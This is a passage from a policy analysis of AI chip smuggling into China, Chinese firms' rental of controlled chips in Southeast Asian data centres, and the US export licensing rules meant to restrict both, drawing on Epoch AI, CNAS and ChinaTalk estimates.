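Known cases show only part of the trade. To estimate the whole, Epoch AI calculated the quantity smuggled in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. The first starts from evidence of diversion, meaning chips that left legitimate supply chains:

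total smuggled = (alleged quantity × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected.

The allegations in the database add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may have ended up elsewhere. For Supermicro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It also treats the reports in general as about 80 per cent accurate.

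The second calculation starts from evidence of resale inside China:

total smuggled = (number of sellers × chips sold by each) ÷ share of the trade that passes through such sellers.

Journalists supplied most of the evidence. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers handled 1,600 chips each, which is near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, they would sell 120,000 chips a year. If 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total smuggled that year would be about 146,000.

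None of these inputs is known exactly, so Epoch AI gives each a range. A computer draws a random value from every range and calculates one possible total, then repeats this many times. The median is the middle total, and the reported range covers the central 90 per cent of totals.

| Evidence used | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
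| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their draws, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the range because a very high draw from one estimate is rarely paired with a very high draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two sets of evidence have unrelated errors, but the evidence overlaps. Several cases appear in both sets, and some of the chips that journalists saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme. A more cautious method would pick one of the two estimates at random for each draw, which would leave the range about as wide as the original ranges.

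The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production. Adding the median estimate brings the total to 1.86 million, of which 35 per cent would be smuggled. At the ends of the range of smuggling estimates, the share would be 19 per cent or 57 per cent. These figures exclude chips abroad that Chinese customers use over a network.

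### What drives the number

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the database, or 89 per cent, so the result depends heavily on two cases, neither of which has gone to trial. It depends even more on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected.

The table below applies the diversion formula with single values instead of random draws. The calculation assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers reached China and that the allegations are 80 per cent accurate. Its central figure of 610,000 is somewhat above Epoch AI's diversion median, which was calculated from the full ranges of values.

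| Share of smuggling detected | No missing Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 260,000 | 330,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The inconsistency has a limited effect because the median is about 25 per cent in both. Raising the upper limit from 60 to 80 per cent lowers only the bottom of the resulting range, from about 260,000 to 190,000 in the middle column.

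The median is harder to defend because no one has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI based it on the detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

Using a single detection rate also assumes that large schemes are as hard to detect as small ones. At 25 per cent, three chips escaped notice for every one in the database. This is plausible for small traders with a few dozen chips, but less so for schemes as large as Supermicro's. If Supermicro and Megaspeed were the only schemes of their size, and the 25 per cent rate applied only to the smaller cases, the total would fall from 610,000 to about 225,000, below Epoch AI's published range.

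Some large schemes probably remain hidden, though. Supermicro's alleged scheme ran in 2024 and 2025, but the public learned of it only in March 2026, long after BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. The resale evidence, which does not depend on the detection rate, still points to several hundred thousand chips. Large-scale smuggling could also explain much of the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records.

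The December indictment raises the possibility that the two largest entries in the database partly overlap. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case as different companies with different suppliers, but some Supermicro servers may have moved on Megaspeed's behalf. The entries would overlap only if those servers were also among Megaspeed's recorded imports, and prosecutors have not said that they were.

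### Two other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated smuggling for 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used its work as the starting point for an estimate that included 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians, in H100-equivalents:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
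| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly, because the median of a sum differs from the sum of medians when the distributions are lopsided.

Much of the disagreement is about which types of chip reached China. CNAS estimated 136,000 chips for 2024 and Epoch AI 169,000, a difference of 24 per cent. In H100-equivalents the difference is 54 per cent, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s. The Supermicro indictment supports this assumption, as do press reports that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market.

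The three estimates are similar in size, but this is weak confirmation because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and the volume each handled. If those ranges are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. CNAS's own range for 2024, from 17,000 to 772,000 chips, better reflects how uncertain the resale evidence is.

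### Why chips differ from Russia's electronics

Russian arms makers mostly need cheap parts that are sold almost everywhere. Gerut cites a Ukrainian government count of 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them American. AI processors are a small fraction of the nearly one trillion chips sold worldwide each year. A distributor of microcontrollers has thousands of ordinary customers and little reason to keep track of any one of them.

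Nvidia and a few server makers supply most of the AI systems that smugglers want, and one order can be worth more than $100 million. Orders that large attract attention, as the blocked $170 million purchase shows, and a shell company that orders thousands of servers has nowhere to run them. The machines also carry serial numbers, which Gigabyte used to find the buyer of a single rack a year later.

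Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and a spokesperson called diversion "a recipe for failure". Lack of support must make a large installation harder to run, but the prices Chinese buyers pay suggest that they can run the systems without it. A university with a few dozen chips may hardly need Nvidia's help. Such small purchases resemble the Russian trade in components and will be about as hard to stop.

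The high value that makes chip orders conspicuous also raises the reward for diverting them. Epoch AI records one seller who bought about $50 million of chips and resold them for $103 million, and another who turned $180 million into $230 million. These markups of 106 and 28 per cent are not unusual compared with those in the Russian trade, where goods sent on by Russia's neighbours rose in price by about 70 per cent. But the profit per item is far larger, since a 50 per cent markup brings in $200,000 on a $400,000 server and only $10 on a $20 component.

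Because the trade is so concentrated, one investigation can have a large effect. The Supermicro case covers half the computing power in Epoch AI's database, whereas closing one trader in Bishkek would hardly change Russia's supply. An undetected scheme as large as the Supermicro case would do equally large damage to the controls. Enforcement agencies therefore gain more from checking the few hundred largest buyers thoroughly than from inspecting many small parcels.

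## Renting controlled chips in a hub without moving them

A Chinese company can train a model on controlled chips without owning them or bringing them to China. It can pay a data centre in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan to run the chips, and transfer only the finished model to China. Before November 2026 this was generally legal, and it probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did.

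### How a tenant uses the chips

The customer, or a subsidiary registered in a country such as Singapore, signs a contract with the company that owns the servers. For a small job, the customer can rent by the hour. A company that trains large models is more likely to want a whole cluster to itself for years. Its engineers log in from China, load their software and data, and start the training run. When the run ends, they download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

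The weights are easy to move. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second it would reach Shenzhen in a little over two hours:

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 8,000 seconds.

Training data can be much bulkier, especially if it includes video. A thousand terabytes would take three months to send over the same connection, but only a few hours by plane. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the models back to China. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. The ministry also said that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian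 law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

### Why rental was legal

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and BIS did not count computing power as any of these. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping its chips would have required a licence. Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States, as Tan pointed out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026).

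The main limit on renting was who owned the chips. A company with a Chinese parent needed a licence to buy them anywhere in the world, so it had to rent from an independent owner. BIS restated the licence requirement on 31 May 2026, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported a dispute over whether Chinese subsidiaries had been able to buy chips without a licence before then. A lease that handed over the servers themselves could also have counted as a transfer. Epoch AI noted that providers also had to comply with sanctions lists and the rules on forbidden end uses.

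BIS could have restricted rental by attaching conditions to its chip export licences, but according to Tan it had not done so. It was less clear whether BIS could regulate the cloud service itself. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over a network, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November 2026 rule instead requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies that rented out chips may still have to defend some old contracts.

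### Who rents, and how much

Chinese companies have used this route since the first controls. The speech-recognition company iFlytek could not buy A100s after October 2022 but could rent them through third parties, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. Alibaba and ByteDance later moved training of their newest language models to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that training has shifted steadily abroad since April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. Rental therefore seems to have grown partly because the H20 restriction closed a legal source of chips.

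Press reports give chip counts for three large tenants. Tan cites the figures for Tencent and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The ByteDance figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026).

| Tenant | Landlord or location | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,200 |
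| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Data centres in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 |

These add up to about 121,000 H100-equivalents, counting INF Tech's chips as B200s. The total rented is certainly larger. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimated it at about 1.03 million in spring 2026 (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). He used tender documents and press reports to give each known or suspected cluster a range of sizes, and added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres. He then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals, and ran the same kind of simulation as Epoch AI did for smuggling. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

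The three counted tenants make up only about an eighth of that median, so most of it depends on the size of the Johor cluster and on the multiplier, which no one has measured. Some of the clusters may also have been unfinished.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead started from the world's supply. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to firms that do not rent out chips left 16 million, and removing the chips that American AI labs use left 11 million. After going through the remaining smaller buyers, King estimated that about 9 million were available to rent, which is the most that Chinese companies could have been renting. Her lower bound, based on reported deals, was 670,000, and she thought the true figure was probably close to it. This lower bound is similar to Zakaria's median, but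 the two draw on much the same press reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Chinese companies can probably use these chips for large-scale training, although Zakaria doubted it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a cluster have to exchange results very quickly, but they are in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also indicate that large-scale training does take place overseas. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle than the delay, as a reader of the article suggested.

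### Rental compared with smuggling

| | Rental abroad | Smuggling into China |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, median | 1.03 million (spring 2026) | 660,000 (to the end of 2025) |
| Range | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Price | About $80,000 per B200 in Tencent's contract | About $375,000 per B300 at recent grey-market prices |
| US law | Generally legal until November 2026 | Illegal |
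| Reliability | Maker's support, but access can end | No official support, but the buyer keeps the chips |
| Who can see it | The landlord and perhaps its suppliers | Brokers, and sometimes customs or investigators |

The ranges for rental and smuggling overlap so much that rental could be the smaller of the two. With Zakaria's lower median for smuggling, 452,000, rental would be more than twice as large.

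Renting is now much cheaper than buying smuggled chips. Tencent's $1.2 billion contract comes to $80,000 a chip. Even if that paid for only one year, four years would cost $320,000, less than a smuggled B300, and the rent also covers the building, electricity and repairs. The advantage was smaller in 2025. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, or $41,000 for each B200. Epoch AI's range for resale prices goes up to twice that. At that price, a smuggled B200 would have cost about as much as Tencent agreed to pay per chip, and the buyer would have owned it.

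Renters can also get newer hardware than any export licence allows. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese developers have begun negotiating for access to systems built on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, though cost and complexity may limit what they get. Smuggling mainly suits buyers who need the chips at home, such as a university that works with sensitive data or a military institute that does not want to rent from a foreign company.

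### Why trade records show nothing

Renting out a server in a hub creates no mirror gap, meaning a mismatch between the exporting and importing countries' trade records. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, Malaysia records an import, and both records are correct. A model trained on the server and later sent to China is a file, which customs offices do not count. If an engineer carries it there on a hard drive, an honest declaration would cover only the drive and its modest value.

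Statistics on trade in services may include the rental fee in a national total for computer services, but they do not list the chips or the user. If a Chinese group pays through a subsidiary in Singapore, the money appears to come from Singapore. Researchers therefore have to work from company accounts, tender documents and journalists' sources. Only the records of the company renting out the chips would show how much each customer uses.

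Chip rental has no close counterpart in the trade with Russia, because an arms maker needs the physical component, such as a microcontroller, to put in the weapon. It could pay a Turkish factory to machine parts, but the parts would still have to cross a border, and customs might record them. The estimates of replaced trade and higher prices from the Russian case therefore cannot be applied to rental. The evidence on banks is more relevant because data-centre owners, like banks, have a business to lose.

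### Does rental defeat the controls?

Supporters of restrictions argue that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow the sale of its output. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, described rental as a loophole that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The argument is largely right for training. Chinese companies can train a model on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia and then run it for users on Huawei chips at home, according to The Online Citizen. They need the best hardware only for training, and they can rent it. Weapons that run AI on the battlefield still need their own chips, as Tan noted, but their models could be trained on a rented cluster.

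Whether a single tenant has enough chips to train a frontier model depends on the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could supply that much computing in about three weeks. The leading models of 2026 need far more, and Tan relayed the objection that individual tenants are too small to matter, because INF Tech had orders of magnitude fewer chips than it would need to train a new frontier model. But ByteDance's chips in Malaysia have almost 16 times the total computing power of INF Tech's.

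Even so, rental has not cancelled out the controls. By ChinaTalk's figures, it raised the computing power available to Chinese companies from 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reported that Chinese companies were still short of computing power in the spring of 2026, and cited an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much as China's whole AI industry.

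### Does it preserve control?

Defenders of rental point out that the chips stay under a foreign government's jurisdiction. This helps the United States most when the company renting them out is American. US intelligence agencies can legally require American cloud companies to hand over information about foreign customers, and Tan suggests that this could give the agencies insight into Chinese AI development. But cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run. If the company is local, oversight depends on the host government taking an interest, and Malaysia's first response to the hard-drive case suggests that in 2025 it saw the matter mainly as private business.

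Rental also adds modestly to American suppliers' revenue. At $18,000 per H100-equivalent, servers equal to ChinaTalk's median would have cost about $18 billion over several years, while Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 was $215.9 billion, according to Asia Times. Part of the $18 billion went to server makers rather than Nvidia, and while AI chips are scarce, other customers would have bought many of the servers. If the rentals ended, landlords who built data centres around Chinese tenants would lose more than the suppliers.

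The claim that rental reduces demand for Chinese chips is harder to test. Beijing already presses its companies to buy domestic chips and has banned foreign ones from state-funded data centres, as Tom's Hardware reported. If Chinese factories can sell every chip they make, ending rental will not increase their sales this year. It could still raise chip prices and encourage investment, and engineers who can no longer train models on Nvidia chips will have more reason to improve the software for Huawei's. The claim is therefore more likely to hold over five years than over one.

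Their most important claim is that Washington can cut off access to a rented chip but not to a smuggled one. Tan presents this as a reason to wait, because the United States can use the threat only once and China might retaliate, as it did with restrictions on rare earths in 2025. But waiting also has a drawback, because a cutoff would not affect models that tenants had already finished and taken home.

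The November 2026 rule shows how slow a cut-off can be. A week before it took effect, Chinese companies were already trying to reserve capacity abroad, according to three unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The rule then gave companies already renting out chips 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In 90 days, ByteDance's 36,000 chips could do more than 60 times the computing used in DeepSeek V3's final training run.

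A sudden cut-off would do more damage, but developers save copies of the weights throughout training. A tenant that downloads them regularly would lose only the work done since its last download and could continue on chips in China, though more slowly and after adapting its software. The United States also cannot switch off servers already in Malaysia and can only threaten to block the landlord's next delivery. Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026) likewise limits new clusters but leaves existing ones running.

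A cut-off is therefore unlikely to stop a model that is well into training, but it can hold back later ones. It is still a serious threat to companies that have reserved chips for five to seven years, as many Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia have.

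## The US licensing rules for hub countries and their data centres

The United States has written two general rules for chips in third countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many chips most countries could receive. The November 2026 rule replaced it with licences that depend mainly on who will use the chips and whether the country has a high risk of diversion.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

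BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office. Until then, companies in most countries could buy advanced AI chips without a US licence. The rule introduced a licence requirement for the whole world, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) set out, and then made exceptions according to how far Washington trusted the country and the buyer. It sorted countries into three tiers:

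- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and Britain, could trade chips among themselves almost freely.
- The countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, stayed under a near-total ban.
- Everyone else, from Singapore and the UAE to Poland and Switzerland, faced a cap.

The cap for a country in this last group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

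Large operators could get round the cap by becoming trusted buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two versions of this status. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. Other companies could apply to build in a named country, with computing power limited to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

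Caps limit both smuggling and rental, because a hub cannot resell or rent out chips it never receives. Megaspeed, the Singapore company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Under a cap of 50,000 H100s for all of Malaysia, it would have needed trusted status to buy so many, and BIS would have had a reason to examine its owners and sites before the sale.

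The caps applied equally to countries with no record of diversion. The European Commission objected that only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods move freely among all 27. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft argued that countries under a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument was weak for 2025, when Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for China, but stronger for later years.

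In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with the dozens of countries in the capped group.

### Eighteen months of guidance and deals

BIS replaced the rule with guidance that listed warning signs of diversion. The guidance also told suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for weapons of mass destruction or for Chinese military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental remained free of controls.

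The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also left doubt about an older licence requirement, which BIS took a year to resolve. The requirement, which covers sales to companies with Chinese parents, dated from November 2023, and the rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). A seller could therefore argue that the requirement lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rejected that reading on 31 May 2026 because the requirement predated the rule. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that it was unclear how many chips Chinese companies' foreign branches had bought in the meantime.

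The same guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres go on using and servicing their chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS neither defined the phrase nor set a timetable. An operator's lenders therefore could not know how long it would be allowed to keep running.

The US negotiated with the largest buyers country by country. It agreed to supply chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in return for investment and security commitments, and it used trade talks to seek help with export controls from Malaysia and others. The US can demand more from a host country this way than through a general rule. But this approach gives other countries no standard to meet, and a host country can wait in the hope of better terms.

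### A licence for data centres with Chinese tenants

BIS issued the November 2026 rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The 132-page rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the term used in other documents. According to a footnote, an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, changed the term. The rule covers the same AI chips as before.

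Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million TPP. The licence requirement depends on where the tenant has its headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as covering data centres inside embargoed countries.

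Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells servers to an independent data centre in Johor that has promised Alibaba the use of 2,000 H100s. The manufacturer needs a licence if it knows about the contract, even though the chips will stay outside China and no Chinese company will own them. The same rule applies if the customer is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and BIS expects both suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

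The data centre might instead open with only Malaysian customers and take on Alibaba two years later. Its owner or operator would then need the licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. BIS can require this because US rules treat a change in the use of a controlled item as a transfer, even if the item does not move. The chip is still the legally controlled item. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, concluded that the rule narrows BIS's old position that cloud computing is not an export but does not, on its face, abandon it entirely.

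A foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts is normally exempt from US export rules. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS has also removed this exemption for machines containing the covered chips when a company knows they are for a data centre that needs a licence.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose products and videos for each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover a lot of chips, because ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems. It is also hard to enforce, because a company can use the same chips to train a language model when they are not ranking videos, and the data centre's owner may not notice.

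A Chinese company could also use a hub to have its own AI chips made. Factories such as TSMC must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they have specified evidence that it isn't. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. A design firm in Singapore with a hidden Chinese backer should therefore find it harder to pass off an AI processor as something else.

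### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

The newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so 333 chips, or 42 servers of eight, reach the threshold. When a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The B300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, performing about 15,000 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000. It therefore takes only 200 B300s to reach the threshold, fewer than three of the 72-chip racks that turned up in Shanghai. The B300's 8-bit speed is close to the B200's, so those 200 chips supply only about 60 per cent as much 8-bit computing as the 758 H100s that reach the same threshold.

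DeepSeek V3's final training run, at about 2.8 million chip-hours, would occupy 758 H100s for

2,800,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or five months. A model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card, would take about four weeks to train on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Over a whole year, 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed could carry out roughly 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above that level, but the leading models of 2026 need far more.

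A tenant below the threshold can therefore do serious research, adapt existing models and train small ones, but cannot compete at the frontier from a single site. All three large tenants with public chip counts are well above the threshold. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is about 7 times the threshold, Tencent's in Japan 45 times, and ByteDance's in Malaysia 108 times.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not limit how much work a tenant does over time. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold even though it gets 6.1 million chip-hours, enough for two V3 runs, while a company that rents 800 for one afternoon exceeds it.

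### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. This applies to any quantity, whether or not the user is Chinese. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without applying for a licence, while the Malaysian company YTL has to apply. But the exemption does not cover the licence for Chinese tenants. Oracle, which runs a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor, would still need that licence to supply more than 12 million TPP, unless the chips ran only recommender systems.

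The four Southeast Asian countries all appear in the smuggling or rental cases. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because none of the largest cases involves it. BIS may be concerned about rental, since ByteDance's subsidiary TikTok has announced a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará, but BIS has not named that project as a reason.

The Gulf states are not on the list because BIS covers them through separate licence requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores the older requirements for country groups D:1 and D:4, which US export rules restrict because of national security and missile technology concerns. Those groups include the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

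The main countries missing from the rule's list are Japan, Taiwan and India. Tencent rents chips in Japan, some of the servers in the Supermicro case allegedly passed through Taiwan, and C4ADS traced restricted chips to China and Hong Kong through India. The rule's summary doesn't explain why they were left out. Japan and Taiwan are close partners with their own export controls, and a data centre there still needs a licence for a large Chinese tenant. India is the more obvious gap for smugglers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. How quickly countries are added will matter, because India's sales of sensitive goods to Russia rose and collapsed within about a year.

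### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It listed possible responses: restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status for the countries in US export rules, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

These threats resemble the secondary sanctions on banks that dealt with Russia, but they work differently.

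| | Executive Order 14114 on Russia | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the penalty | A foreign bank | A country, or companies and people involved |
| What triggers it | A significant transaction of a listed kind | Toleration of evasion |
| What is at stake | Accounts in the United States | Chips and access to the American market |
| What compliance takes | Refusing payments | Laws, inspectors and prosecutions |

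A bank can stop a payment within hours and keep the whole benefit of doing so, whereas a hub government needs months or years to build up enforcement. US import restrictions would also hurt unrelated industries in the hub country, such as furniture making, as well as its data centres. These restrictions are the heaviest threat BIS has made, but they would probably need a legal basis outside export-control law, so BIS may be unable to impose them alone.

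The bigger weakness is that BIS's summary does not define toleration, so a host government cannot tell whether policing its traders would protect it. A customs service that seizes servers also produces evidence that smugglers use its airport. Unless BIS counts the seizure in the government's favour, the government might be safer not looking for smuggled servers.

Suppliers may respond sooner than governments, as banks did in the Russian case. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026). It has also reportedly halted server shipments to four of the five countries, which goes well beyond what the rule requires. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

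### The deadlines and the first effects

The rule was in force before most companies could have read it, and the remaining dates come quickly:

- 21 December 2026: qualifying shipments that were already on their way must have arrived.
- 19 January 2027: public comments close.
- 17 February 2027: data centres that already served Chinese tenants above the threshold must have a licence to continue, or face export restrictions.

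The February deadline may not give BIS enough time. A 1995 executive order gives BIS and the other agencies involved up to 90 days to settle a licence application or refer it to the president. A landlord that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the last day, and one that first had to trace its tenant's ownership could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. Meanwhile, BIS will also receive applications for ordinary sales to five more countries. BIS could help by extending the deadline for anyone who has applied in time, or by approving low-risk buyers as a group, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done.

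The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about $80,000 a chip, the price in Tencent's contract, that would pay for 157,000 B200s, or 360,000 H100-equivalents. This is about a third of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all Chinese rentals abroad, so the rule seems to have had a large effect within three weeks. But some of the contracts may only be delayed, and some may have had nothing to do with Chinese tenants.

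SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and serve users from abroad, which would reverse the pattern of recent years. This makes sense under the new rule, because a company can divide answering users among many small sites more easily than it can divide a training run. Training at home would increase demand for smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that would power roughly 1.1 million H100s, which is above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 but within its range.

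### Disputed points

Landlords face the most legal risk over past rentals. BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and, according to Morrison Foerster, makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments. BIS's own advisory opinions on cloud computing weaken its case. However, BIS could argue that the older requirement already applies to some rentals, because it covers chips exported "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. A landlord that bought a cluster to fill a single ByteDance contract arguably bought it for ByteDance. A landlord that bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese tenant has a much better defence.

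The exemption for American companies gives Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle an advantage over local competitors in the five countries because they can promise customers delivery without waiting for a licence. Its security rationale is that Washington can demand these companies' records. But the charges in the Supermicro case suggest that American ownership does not guarantee against diversion, and Oracle's cluster in Johor may be the largest that any Chinese company rents. Host countries that want their own cloud industry will see the exemption as protection for American business, which makes it harder to ask for their help.

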